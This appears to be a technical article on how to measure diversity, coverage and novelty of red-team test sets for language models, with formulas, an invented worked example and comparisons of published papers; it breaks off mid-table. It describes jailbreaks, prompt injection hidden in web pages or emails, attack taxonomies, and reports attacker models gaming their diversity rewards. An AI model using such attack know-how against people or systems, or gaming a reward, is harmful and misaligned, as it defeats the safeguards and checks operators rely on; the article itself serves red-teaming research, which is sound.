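# Diversity, coverage and novelty of red-team test sets: what each measures and how to tell them apart

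## What the three properties are and what each is measured against

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find its failures before someone hostile does. A red-team test set is a collection of inputs that a person or program has written to make the model fail. Authors who publish such a set may claim that its tests differ from one another (diversity), that they exercise much of a stated space of possibilities (coverage), or that they reveal failures nobody had recorded (novelty). Measuring each property requires different information, and a high score on one does not imply a high score on another, though some authors offer it as proof.

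### Basic terms

The target model is the model or agent under test. A test succeeds if it makes the target fail, so testers need a way to decide whether it did. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, give the examples of a classifier that recognises offensive text and a Python function that looks for a social security number in the reply. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, attack agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, where a program checks the simulated environment afterwards to see whether the attacker achieved its goal. Other testers use a second language model or a person as the judge.

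The attack success rate (ASR) is either the share of tests that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one test succeeds. An attacker that makes ten attempts at each of a hundred scenarios and succeeds exactly once in each has an ASR of 10% by test and 100% by scenario. Perez and colleagues count tests, and their half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. Damianakis and Psounis count scenarios, and in one of their configurations they allow up to 601 attempts at each.

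A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, which is aimed mostly at agents, the attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user.

Attacks that work by the same construction form an attack family, whatever their wording or topic. For example, a thousand prompts that each ask the model to play a character without rules belong to one family. A taxonomy is an organised list of such families, and a technique is a family as named in a particular taxonomy. PIATLAS, the taxonomy behind AutoPI, sorts prompt injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. The distance between the embeddings of two tests is a common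 measure of how different the tests are.

### The definitions

Let S be a test set containing n tests. Let d(x, y) be the distance between tests x and y, which is zero when they are the same and larger the more they differ.

Diversity(S) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(x, y), summed over all pairs of tests in S

Diversity can be measured as the mean distance between pairs of tests in the set S. Anyone who has the tests and an embedding model can compute it in a few minutes, which probably explains some of its popularity. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses this form, taking the mean cosine distance between all pairs of valid attacks on a given behaviour. The formula's only inputs are S and the distance measure, so the result can't show what S lacks.

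Coverage(S, R) = (number of categories of R that S hits) / (number of categories in R)

R is the reference space, the list or grid of categories that supplies the denominator. Measuring coverage therefore requires a partition and a way to label each test with its category. A model asked to write an attack with one technique may use a different one or combine several, so Damianakis and Psounis label every injection after the run, from its text alone.

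Coverage also depends on what counts as a hit. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a threat category as covered once a single test scores above a detection threshold. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 14 safety policies by eight languages and counts a cell as covered only when the attacker finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts among 10,000 generated ones. The same test set could score 100% under the first rule and zero under the second.

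Novelty(S, K) = (1/n) × Σ min d(x, k), where the sum runs over the tests x in S and the minimum over the entries k in K

K is the reference corpus, a dated collection of known failures. The formula averages the distance from each test in the set to its closest known failure. A test that is very close to one old attack is not novel, even if it is far from ten thousand others. The corpus is dated because a test loses novelty as other people publish similar attacks. A corpus with too few known failures makes tests look more novel than they are.

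### Where the ideas came from

Coverage comes from software testing, where engineers have used it since the 1960s. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) surveys the field. The simplest measures it describes are the percentage of a program's statements that the tests execute and the percentage of its branches. Testers can use such a percentage to grade a test set, or stop testing once it passes a chosen level. The denominator is the total number of statements or branches, which can be counted from the program itself. A language model has no comparable list of ways to fail, so somebody has to write one, and every coverage score for a red-team test set depends on that person's judgement. Even for software, Zhu and colleagues found that the exact relationship between an adequacy score and the correctness of the program remained unclear.

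The novelty score comes from evolutionary computation, which breeds programs by variation and selection. Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). Their longer treatment, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), includes an experiment with a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends. Selecting for closeness to the exit trapped the search in dead ends near it. The search produced robots that reached the exit in significantly fewer trials when it selected only for behaviour unlike anything seen before.

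Lehman and Stanley score a behaviour by its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel when they arose. The archive contains only what the search itself has produced, so an attacker that starts with an empty archive would get full credit for rediscovering a jailbreak that has been public for years. This is harmless if the aim is to keep a search moving, but it cannot support a claim to have found a new failure, which is why K in the definition above has to come from outside the search. Their score also compares a behaviour with others in the current population, so it partly measures diversity.

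Diversity scores came from research on text generation, where researchers worried that language models repeat themselves. A standard measure there was Self-BLEU. BLEU counts how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts, and Self-BLEU uses the other texts in the same set as the references. A low score means the texts share little wording.

Perez and colleagues brought these concerns to automated red-teaming in 2022. One language model wrote questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The researchers then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing offensive answers. In the most aggressive setting, over 40% of its questions succeeded, but 78% contained the word "invisible" because the model kept repeating one question that worked. This is still the standard example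 of why a success rate alone is not enough.

The same paper already conflates diversity with coverage. It calls for diverse tests to "maximize test coverage", but it measures Self-BLEU, which involves no categories. A more recent paper, *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), goes further. It generates attacks on personal assistants that keep long-term memory files, crosses nine risk categories with twelve attack strategies, and counts how many of the 108 combinations its successful attacks fill. That count measures coverage as defined here, but the paper reports it under the heading "Coverage Diversity" and concludes from it that the samples are diverse. They may well be diverse, but the count can't establish this, because it would be the same if a generator filled every cell once and put the remaining thousand attacks into a single cell.

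In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) offer what they call a new definition of diversity, based on a grid of risk categories and attack styles. They rightly object that embedding distances can miss real variation in attack strategy, but replacing a distance with a partition changes what is being measured. One of the diversity metrics in *ASPIRE* (2026) is the probability that two vulnerabilities drawn at random belong to different categories. This fits the diversity formula if d is 1 for different categories and 0 for the same one, so it is a diversity score, although it needs a taxonomy. It does not measure coverage, because a set spread evenly over three categories scores about two thirds whether the taxonomy has three categories or thirty.

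### Choosing the question

A tester can avoid most of this confusion by settling on a question before choosing a score.

Diversity measures how much the attacks in a test set differ from one another. It matters a great deal when the attacks will be used to train the next model. *GPT-Red* (2026), on OpenAI's automated attacker, requires that a strong attacker not collapse to a single style, even for the same goal and environment. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added machine-generated attacks to a model's training, and the attacks clustered on two templates. The success rate of an attack family outside the training data then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. That change is in the wrong direction, although five points in one experiment is weak evidence.

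Testers need to measure coverage to find out what they have left untested. Damianakis and Psounis argue that a target is only as robust as it is against the class of attack that works best on it. If a tester records how often the target survives a determined attacker in each class tested, the lowest of those rates can't be below the lowest rate across all classes. It will be higher if the tester skipped the class that the target survives least often. Partial coverage can therefore err only by making the target look safer than it is.

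They illustrate the gap with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one technique that imitates the markup of a conversation. The example is a little awkward for the argument because the general attacker could presumably use that technique too. It may have done worse because it didn't push hard enough, not because it missed a category. A coverage score that gives full credit for one hit would not show that.

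Novelty measures whether a test set revealed failures that were not already known, so it depends on whose knowledge is the baseline. An attack that has circulated on forums for two years can be novel relative to a company's own incident log but not relative to the public record, and both comparisons are legitimate. Wei and colleagues report 47 validated vulnerabilities in one open-weight model, twelve of them novel attack patterns. A reader can check the 47 by rerunning the prompts, but checking the twelve also requires the list of patterns that counted as known.

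### All attempts, or only the successes

The formulas don't specify what goes into S. A tester can include every attempt or only those that made the target fail, and the choice changes what each score means.

| | S holds all attempts | S holds only successes |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | How much the attacker varies its tests | How much the tests that broke the target vary |
| Coverage | Which categories the tester has tried | In which categories the target has broken |
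| Novelty | How far the attacker has moved from known attacks | How far the failures found lie from known failures |

Software testers measure coverage over all the tests they run. Zhu and colleagues state that the measures they survey do not depend on whether the program's outputs were correct. Red-teamers often count only the attacks that succeed. AutoPI prompts an attacker model for an injection in each of the 132 sub-techniques, so its coverage over attempts is close to complete by design and would be uninformative. Damianakis and Psounis therefore report coverage over successes, which is over 90% of techniques against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B.

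The difference between counting attempts and counting successes is clearest when a category is empty. If attempts are counted, an empty category means that nobody tried it, but if successes are counted, it could also mean that the target resisted or that the attacker's tests in that category were poor. Li and colleagues run two kinds of attack: one tries to plant a malicious instruction in the assistant's lasting files, and the other starts with the instruction already planted. Within the first 500 successes, the first kind had filled more than 65 of the 108 combinations and the second more than 95. Planting is harder, with a success rate of 20.1% against 46.1%. So some of the forty or so combinations that the planting attacks left empty may be ones where the assistant resists, and others may be ones where the generator had made few good attempts. The count of successes alone is not enough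 to distinguish them. Hu and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in their own metric, where a higher value means either a better attacker or a less safe target.

Papers differ on whether they measure diversity across all attacks or only successful ones. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* scores attacks whether or not they succeeded, after dropping those under 20 characters, those of 1,500 characters or more, and those in which the attacker model opened with a refusal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) scores only successful attacks, and an untrained attacker's successes were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports diversity at a range of toxicity thresholds, which is a transparent approach because readers can see how diversity changes with the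 bar for success.

Keeping only successes creates two further problems. First, attackers succeed different numbers of times, and some scores depend on the size of the set. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) therefore draws 100 random subsets of equal size from each attacker's successes and averages their Self-BLEU. More successes also give more chances to hit a category, so Damianakis and Psounis add a comparison of coverage at equal sample size. Second, the judge's mistakes affect every score. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless reply, the test that produced it joins S and may count as covering a category that the target defended.

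Choosing whether to score all attempts or only the successful ones is easier for novelty. A failed attempt can still be novel, since a random string of characters is far from every known attack but doesn't make the model fail. A tester who wants to know whether an attacker is still exploring can reasonably score all its attempts, but a claim to have found new failures must be based on the successful ones.

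## A worked example in which the three scores disagree

An invented example shows how far the three scores can diverge. Suppose each attack is a point in a square four units wide, and the straight-line distance between two points measures how different the attacks are. Grid lines at the whole numbers divide the square into 16 unit cells, which serve as the reference space. The reference corpus contains four known failures, at the centres of the corner cells: (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 3.5), (3.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 3.5).

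Three testers each submit four tests, all of which made the target fail:

- Set A: (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 3.5), (3.5, 0.5), (3.5, 3.5)
- Set B: (1.7, 1.7), (1.7, 1.9), (1.9, 1.7), (1.9, 1.9)
- Set C: (1.9, 1.9), (1.9, 2.1), (2.1, 1.9), (2.1, 2.1)

Set A repeats the four known failures. Sets B and C are tight clusters near the middle, and C is B shifted 0.2 right and 0.2 up.

### The arithmetic

Four tests make six pairs. In A, four of the pairs are 3 apart and the two diagonal pairs are √(3² + 3²) = 4.243 apart. In both B and C, four of the pairs are 0.2 apart and the two diagonal pairs are 0.283 apart.

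Diversity(A) = (4 × 3 + 2 × 4.243) / 6 = 3.41

Diversity(B) = Diversity(C) = (4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.283) / 6 = 0.23

A has one test in each of the four corner cells, so its coverage is 4/16. B's tests all fall in the single cell between 1 and 2 on both axes, so B scores 1/16. C has one test in each of the four cells that meet at (2, 2), so it also scores 4/16.

A has zero novelty because each of its tests is a known failure. Every test in B is closest to the known failure at (0.5, 0.5), while each test in C is closest to a different known failure, 1.4 away on each axis.

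Novelty(B) = (1.70 + 1.84 + 1.84 + 1.98) / 4 = 1.84

Novelty(C) = √(1.4² + 1.4²) = 1.98

| | Diversity | Coverage | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 3.41 | 4/16 | 0 |
| Set B | 0.23 | 1/16 | 1.84 |
| Set C | 0.23 | 4/16 | 1.98 |

A and C tie on coverage but are opposites on diversity and novelty. B and C tie on diversity, but C has four times the coverage because its cluster happens to sit where the grid lines cross. The two clusters are the same size, so C spans no more of the square than B does. The equivalent in a real test set would be four nearly identical prompts that a labeller puts in four different categories.

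### Changing only the references

Now suppose the corpus contains only one known failure, (0.5, 0.5). The distances from A's tests to it are 0, 3, 3 and 4.24, so A's novelty rises from 0 to 2.56. B stays at 1.84 because that failure was already the closest one to each of its tests. C rises to 2.12, so A moves from last place on novelty to first.

Coverage is just as easy to change by choosing different cells. With four large cells, each two units wide, in place of the 16 small ones, A and C both score 100% and B scores 25%. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Redrawing the districts on a map changes the rate in each district, even though nobody has moved. The effect also occurs with real attackers. Damianakis and Psounis report three that each cover all six PIATLAS classes but reach 31, 22 and 21 of its 34 techniques.

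The twelve tests stayed the same throughout. Novelty scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same corpus, and coverage scores only if they use the same categories.

### Why no score can stand in for another

No diversity formula based only on pairwise distances can replace a separate coverage score. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, on the grounds that people want a diverse set because it covers different areas of the space of possible outputs. That is a fair description of the goal, but they define a diversity measure as a function of the pairwise distances alone. B and C have the same six distances, so every such function must give them the same value, even though their coverage differs fourfold.

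The mean distance used here can also score clustered points above evenly spread ones, as Mironov and Prokhorenkova show with 16 points in a unit square. Putting four points on each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points evenly gives only 0.71. In the 4 by 4 square, 16 tests placed on the four points of A have a diversity of 2.73 but cover only 4 of the 16 cells, while 16 tests at the cell centres have a diversity of 2.14 and cover every cell.

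Novelty can't be worked out from the other two scores either. When the corpus shrank, A's novelty rose from 0 to 2.56 while its diversity and coverage stayed the same. High novelty also doesn't imply anything about the other two scores. Four copies of (1.9, 1.9) have the same novelty as C, 1.98, but a diversity of zero and a coverage of 1/16. *Recommender Systems* (2012) makes the same distinction for lists of recommended items.

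Lehman and Stanley's novelty score mixes the two kinds of distance, since it also counts neighbours in the current population. With the four known failures as the archive and a single neighbour, B and C would both score 0.2, because the closest neighbour of each test is another test in the same set. The score would not reflect how far the tests are from the known failures.

The scores also respond differently when a set grows. Coverage counts the cells that a set hits, so an extra test can never lower it. Diversity and novelty are averages, and an extra test can lower both. For example, merging A and C gives a set that contains every failure either tester found and covers 8 of the 16 cells. But its diversity is 1.99, well below A's, and its novelty is 0.99, half of C's.

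Adding items to a set can lower its mean pairwise distance, which Xie, Xu and colleagues (2021) treat as a defect in *How Much Space Has Been Explored?*. They study measures for sets of candidate drug molecules, and one of their axioms is that adding molecules must never lower the score, since anyone can filter a large set down to a smaller one. The argument carries over reasonably well to red-team test sets, though an average has the advantage of falling when a varied set is padded with near-copies of one attack.

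Coverage also helps a tester who has a large pool of attacks but can run only some of them. It is submodular, meaning that a test never adds more coverage to a set than it would have added to a smaller part of that set. *Local Search for Max-Sum Diversification* (2016) gives the number of types present in a set as a well-known example of a submodular function. The tester can therefore choose greedily, at each step taking the attack that adds the most new categories. This method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable value, as *MiA-Signature* (2026) notes in a different setting, the choice of summaries for a long text. The guarantee no longer applies once the objective includes a diversity term that can fall when a similar item is added.

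Enlarging the corpus of known failures never raises novelty, because each test either keeps its closest known failure or gets a closer one. Refining the categories can raise or lower coverage. If every category splits into the same number of parts, coverage falls or stays the same, as it does for A and C when four cells become 16. An uneven split can raise it. B covers one of the four large cells, or 25%. Cutting only that cell, along the lines x = 1.8 and y = 1.8, leaves one of B's tests in each of the four pieces, so B now covers four of seven cells, or 57%. Real taxonomies are also uneven. PIATLAS has eight techniques for obfuscation and four for scenario framing, so an attacker who is good at obfuscation can gain more than one who is good at scenario framing when coverage is scored by technique instead of class.

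### When a diverse set can lack novelty

Set A is as spread out as its corpus and contains nothing new. Whether that combination is possible depends on the corpus. Let D be the corpus's diameter, meaning the largest distance between any two known failures, and suppose that every test lies within a distance e of some known failure. Take any two tests x and y, and let k and l be the known failures closest to them. The direct distance from x to y can't exceed the length of the detour through k and l:

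d(x, y) ≤ d(x, k) + d(k, l) + d(l, y) ≤ e + D + e = D + 2e

If every test lies within e of a known failure, and D is the largest distance between two known failures, then no two tests are more than D + 2e apart. A set that stays near the known failures can therefore be diverse only if those failures are spread out. When they are, a tester can copy the two that are farthest apart and get a pair at distance D with no novelty. Set A reaches the limit, since its e is 0 and its diagonal pairs are 4.24 apart, which is equal to D.

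Averaging the inequality over all pairs connects the two scores directly:

Diversity(S) ≤ D + 2 × Novelty(S, K)

If (0.5, 0.5) is the only known failure, the corpus diameter D is zero, and A's diversity of 3.41 implies that its novelty is at least 1.70. With all four known failures, D is 4.24, which is larger than A's diversity, so that diversity no longer guarantees any novelty. Diversity can therefore be evidence of novelty, but only when it exceeds D.

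Known attacks on language models look much more like the spread-out corpus. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which introduced PIATLAS, merged twenty public prompt-injection datasets and labelled 4,663 curated attack templates from them. The templates span all six classes, with 631 distinct combinations of labels. They are distributed very unevenly, with obfuscation in only 5.4% of them, but anyone can copy these varied attacks because the datasets are public.

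Embeddings spread these attacks out further. When Damianakis and Psounis clustered the templates by embedding, only 0.3% of template pairs from different benchmarks with identical technique labels shared a cluster, compared with 15% of random pairs. This is probably because each benchmark has its own wording. A test set made by copying a few templates from each benchmark would probably get a respectable diversity score without containing any new attacks.

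The proof requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) explains that cosine distance, the usual choice for embeddings, violates it. Two tests that are each at a cosine distance of 0.1 from the same known failure can be 0.38 apart, nearly twice the formula's limit of 0.2. The angle between the embeddings satisfies the inequality, and so does the straight-line distance after scaling every embedding to length one. To use the bound, a tester should compute D, e and both scores with one of those two distances.

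### The links that do hold

A success in a category where the corpus has no entry is new at that level of detail. All four tests in C qualify on the 16-cell grid, because the known failures are in the corners. None of them qualifies on the grid of four large cells, though their distances to the known failures haven't changed. To claim this kind of novelty, a tester has to label the corpus by the same procedure as the tests. A test that is new at that level can still be closer to a known failure than a test that isn't. On the 16-cell grid, a test at (1.05, 0.5) is in a cell with no known failure but is only 0.55 from the one at (0.5, 0.5), while a test at (0, 0) shares that failure's cell and is 0.71 from it.

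High coverage guarantees some spread if the categories are regions of the same space in which the tester measures distance. Full coverage of the 16 cells requires tests in opposite corner cells, which are at least 2.83 apart. It doesn't guarantee a high mean distance, because the set can also contain many duplicates, which lower the mean. In practice the condition is doubtful, because real categories match measured distances much less closely than the cells in the square do. Damianakis and Psounis compared clusters from a general-purpose embedding model with their technique labels and found an agreement of 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Instructing the model to represent how an attack is built rather than the request it contains raised this to 0.51.

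Diversity and coverage may still rise together in ordinary use. *Test Set Diameter* (2015) found a moderate to high correlation between the diversity of test inputs and the share of instructions they executed in three open-source Java systems. Part of the effect came from picking large inputs early, and large inputs may run more code. Such a correlation also depends on the method used to generate the tests. An attacker trained to maximise mean distance could break it by concentrating its attacks in a few widely separated clusters.

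Coverage doesn't count a failure that fits no category. Adding a test at (5, 2), outside the square, would raise C's diversity and novelty but leave its coverage at 4/16. PIATLAS has such a gap by design, since it classifies how the attacker builds the injected text but not how that text reaches the model. Damianakis and Psounis mapped thirteen publicly disclosed incidents to their classes and found that in many of them the key trick was the delivery, such as hiding instructions in an HTML comment. A tester could succeed with all 34 techniques without trying that. Distances between the injected texts wouldn't reflect a change in delivery either if the wording stayed the same. Adding an "other" category helps only a little, because ten unrelated kinds of unforeseen failure would then count as one.

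## Measuring diversity

To measure diversity, a tester decides what to remove from each test, how to represent what is left, and which formula to summarise the differences with. Any of these choices can change the score more than a real change in the attacks would.

### What to mask

Most red-team tests combine a harmful request with a construction meant to make the target comply. If the tester scores the whole text, variety in the requests counts as diversity even when the construction never changes. Suppose an attacker writes ten attacks on each of ten topics. Of the 4,950 pairs, 4,500 compare attacks on different topics. If same-topic pairs are 0.1 apart on average and the others 0.7, the mean distance is 0.65. Raising the same-topic average to 0.4 increases the overall mean only to 0.67.

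One remedy is to replace the request with the same placeholder in every test. The tester can do the same with names, places and other incidental details, which can affect a diversity score a good deal. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests, with or without a persona to guide it. Their diversity score is higher when prompts share fewer words. Averaged over six target models, it was 0.592 without personas and 0.670 when a program generated personas of ordinary users. The attack success rate rose only from 15.3% to 16.0%. Deng and colleagues suggest that details such as age, occupation and family situation add new vocabulary without making an attack more likely to get past a safety filter.

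Shared details can also lower diversity. When every prompt used the same political-strategist persona, diversity fell to 0.553, which Deng and colleagues attribute to wording tied to that persona. That can't be the whole explanation, because prompts that all used a yoga-instructor persona scored 0.633.

Masking can also remove too much. The most successful persona in the experiment was a historical revisionist, which moved requests into earlier eras and so helped them get past the target's safeguards. Deleting everything that came from the persona would delete the attack. Similarly, with shared templates, a tester can safely remove text that the testing software adds to every prompt, but a role-play frame that the attacker wrote is part of what the score should measure.

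If the attacker has encoded the request or scattered it through the prompt, the tester may be unable to remove it cleanly. The tester can then compare only attacks that make the same request, as *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* does, and average the results over requests.

### Shared words

The formula for Self-BLEU is:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/n) × Σ BLEU(x, S without x), summed over the tests x in S

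BLEU(x, R) = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the share of words in x that also occur in the reference texts R, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences in x that do, and so on up to sequences of N words, where the tester chooses N. The factor b lowers the score of a text that is shorter than its references. Authors often report 1 − Self-BLEU, so that a higher number means more diversity.

The harmless requests "describe how sailors tie strong knots" and "describe how bakers tie strong knots" share five of their six words and three of their five pairs of adjacent words. With N = 2, Self-BLEU is √(5/6 × 3/5) = 0.71, so diversity is 0.29. If the second request is instead "explain which ropework seafarers favour", it asks for much the same thing as the first, but diversity is 1 because the two have no words in common.

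The main weakness of Self-BLEU is that it counts paraphrases as diverse. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, describe such measures as capturing only surface variation. Optimising against a diversity score makes the problem worse. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, report that attacker models tend to "reward-hack diversity objectives", meaning that they improve the score without producing the intended variety. Swapping in synonyms is enough to improve a Self-BLEU score, and a trivial edit that moves a text's embedding can improve a distance score.

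A test needs to match only one of its references, so a set of 50 unrelated attacks, each submitted twice, has a Self-BLEU of 1 and a diversity of 0. Larger sets also tend to have lower diversity scores, because each added test gives the phrases in the others more chances to match.

A diversity score computed from a prompt's words doesn't measure variation in anything else, such as an attached image. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) compares attacks on models that accept both images and text. Four of the methods vary the image but keep the text prompt fixed, so their text diversity is 0, although their image diversity ranges from 0.075 to 0.405.

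### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model, or encoder, can recognise that two differently worded requests mean the same thing. If u and v are the embeddings of tests x and y, the cosine distance between the tests is:

d(x, y) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine distance between two tests' embeddings is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Averaging it over all pairs of tests gives the mean pairwise cosine distance. If two of three tests are identical and the third's embedding is at right angles to theirs, the pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, and the mean is 0.67.

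The result depends on what the encoder represents. Su and colleagues point out that embeddings can capture different aspects of a text, such as its meaning or its style. An encoder that mainly captures meaning will place a role-play request for financial fraud close to a plain request for financial fraud, and far from a role-play request about weapons. A tester interested in how attacks work would want the two role-play requests to be close together instead. Damianakis and Psounis got better results by instructing the encoder to represent how a prompt is constructed, but their clusters still only partly matched the technique labels.

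The mean distance can also stay high when most of a set is duplicates, and no encoder can fix this. Suppose a set holds ten copies each of ten unrelated attacks. If the embeddings of unrelated attacks are at right angles, this set has a mean distance of 0.91, and a set of 100 unrelated attacks scores 1. Replacing 90 copies with 90 new, unrelated attacks therefore adds only 0.09.

Su and colleagues tested how 21 embedding-based measures respond to three aspects of diversity: the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items are spread over them (balance), and how much the categories differ (disparity). They built sequences of 10,000-item datasets in which one aspect increased while the other two stayed fixed, and checked whether each measure ordered the datasets correctly. Mean pairwise distance is the most widely used of the 21, but several alternatives outperformed it on all three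 aspects. Graph Entropy, which builds a graph over the embeddings and summarises its structure, performed best overall. Disparity was the hardest aspect to detect.

This is a good reason not to rely on the mean alone, but it is weaker evidence for using Graph Entropy on red-team tests, because the benchmark's natural texts came from Wikipedia and were categorized by topic. A measure that correctly ranks texts by topic variety may still not detect that every attack uses the same construction.

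### The Vendi score

The Vendi score expresses diversity as an effective number of distinct tests. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), adapting a measure that ecologists use for species. The tester fills an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair of tests, with each test having a similarity of 1 to itself. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n sum to 1, so the formula can treat them like shares of a population and take the exponential of their entropy:

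Vendi(S) = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two tests with a similarity of 0.5, K/2 has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, their entropy is 0.562, and the score is exp(0.562) = 1.75. Two identical tests would score 1, and two with a similarity of zero would score 2.

Suppose a set of 100 tests consists of four groups of 25 identical texts, with zero similarity between groups. K/100 has four eigenvalues of 0.25 and the rest are zero, so the Vendi score is 4, the number of distinct texts. Copying every test a thousand times would not change the score. This makes it much easier to interpret than the set's mean distance, which is 0.76.

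The score also depends on balance. If the four groups contain 97, 1, 1 and 1 tests, it falls to 1.18, although the set still contains four unrelated attacks. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores in which a number q, the order, sets how much weight rare items get. The ordinary Vendi score has q = 1. For the uneven set, the score is 4 at q = 0 and 1.06 at q = 2. A low order suits a tester who cares about rare attacks, but q = 0 counts every eigenvalue above zero equally, so a copy that differs by one comma can count as a separate attack.

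The Vendi score also depends on the size of the set. If every pair of tests has a similarity of 0.5, the score is 19 for 100 tests and 63 for 1,000, while the mean distance stays at 0.5. This growth may be reasonable for an effective number, since the larger set does contain more distinct tests. But a tester who reports a higher score than another may only have run the attacker for longer.

The formula also requires the similarity matrix K to be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, because the logarithm of a negative eigenvalue is undefined. *VendiRL* (2025) includes this condition in the definition. Cosine similarities between embeddings always meet it, but a table of similarity ratings from a judge model may not.

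*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) adds a quality score for each item, which in a red-team test set might be the severity of the failure. The combined score can then rise because the failures became more severe, so claims about diversity should still use the plain Vendi score.

### Entropy and Simpson indices

A tester can also label each attack, for example by its technique, and measure how the attacks are spread over the labels. Let pᵢ be the share of attacks with label i and m the number of labels.

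Normalised Shannon entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log m

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Normalised entropy is 1 when all m labels are equally common. The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two tests, drawn at random with replacement, have different labels. For shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, normalised entropy is 0.68 and the Gini-Simpson index is 0.48. For four equal shares, normalised entropy is 1 and the Gini-Simpson index is 0.75.

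These indices are closely related to the Vendi score. If two tests have a similarity of 1 when their labels match and 0 otherwise, the non-zero eigenvalues of K/n are the label shares, and the Vendi score is the exponential of the unnormalised entropy of those shares. Unlike the general Vendi score, a label index treats all labels as equally far apart, so it counts two kinds of role play with separate labels as no more alike than role play and encryption.

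The table below compares the scores on three sets of 100 tests. Texts in different groups share no words, have a cosine similarity of zero and have different labels. Here, m is the number of labels in the set.

| | Four groups of 25 copies | Groups of 97, 1, 1 and 1 | 100 unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − Self-BLEU | 0 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Mean pairwise cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 4 | 1.18 | 100 |
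| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Self-BLEU ranks the uneven set as more diverse than the four equal groups because the uneven set contains three single tests with no copies. Normalised entropy gives four equal groups the same score as 100 unrelated tests.

The choice of m also matters. Suppose an attacker succeeds with only three of the 34 techniques in PIATLAS, equally often with each. Normalised entropy is 1 if m counts only the observed labels, but 0.31 if m is 34. Entropy normalised over observed labels does not reflect labels that never occurred, and it can fall when a new one appears. With 99 successes split evenly over three techniques, a single success with a fourth lowers it from 1 to 0.82, while the Gini-Simpson index rises slightly, from 0.667 to 0.673. Setting m to the size of the taxonomy avoids the drop, but the score then depends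 on a reference space, as coverage does.

What the labels describe matters at least as much. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) extends an earlier method, Rainbow Teaming, and raised the entropy index from 0.89 to 0.95 and the Simpson index from 0.87 to 0.90. But the paper computes both indices from attack success rates in 11 risk categories, such as hate and privacy, so they measure how evenly the target failed across topics. An attacker with a single construction that worked on every topic could have matched these scores.

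One of the 11 categories also had no successful attacks. If the successful attacks were spread equally over the other ten, normalised entropy would still be log 10 / log 11, or 0.96. A score of 0.95 is therefore possible even when no attack succeeds in one category.

### Whether labels should replace distances

In their Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming paper, Wang and colleagues object to both word overlap and embedding distance as measures of diversity, because two prompts can differ greatly on either measure without being different attacks. They make the same objection to the distance filters that earlier methods used to keep training examples varied, and add that choosing a good threshold for these filters is hard.

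They instead use a grid of 154 cells, which crosses 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, such as slang, role play and hypotheticals. One model labels the risk category and estimates the probability that the reply is unsafe, and another labels the style of the prompt. In each cell they keep the prompt with the highest probability of an unsafe reply. They report the share of cells filled and the QD-Score, which is the sum of the kept prompts' probabilities. They also use the labels in training. Each of four attacker models covers some of the styles and is rewarded when its prompt falls in the target cell and draws an unsafe reply.

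The table shows results for their method and two other trained attackers: GFlowNets, which encourages variety among prompt embeddings, and REINFORCE, which has no diversity objective.

| Target model | REINFORCE | GFlowNets | Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
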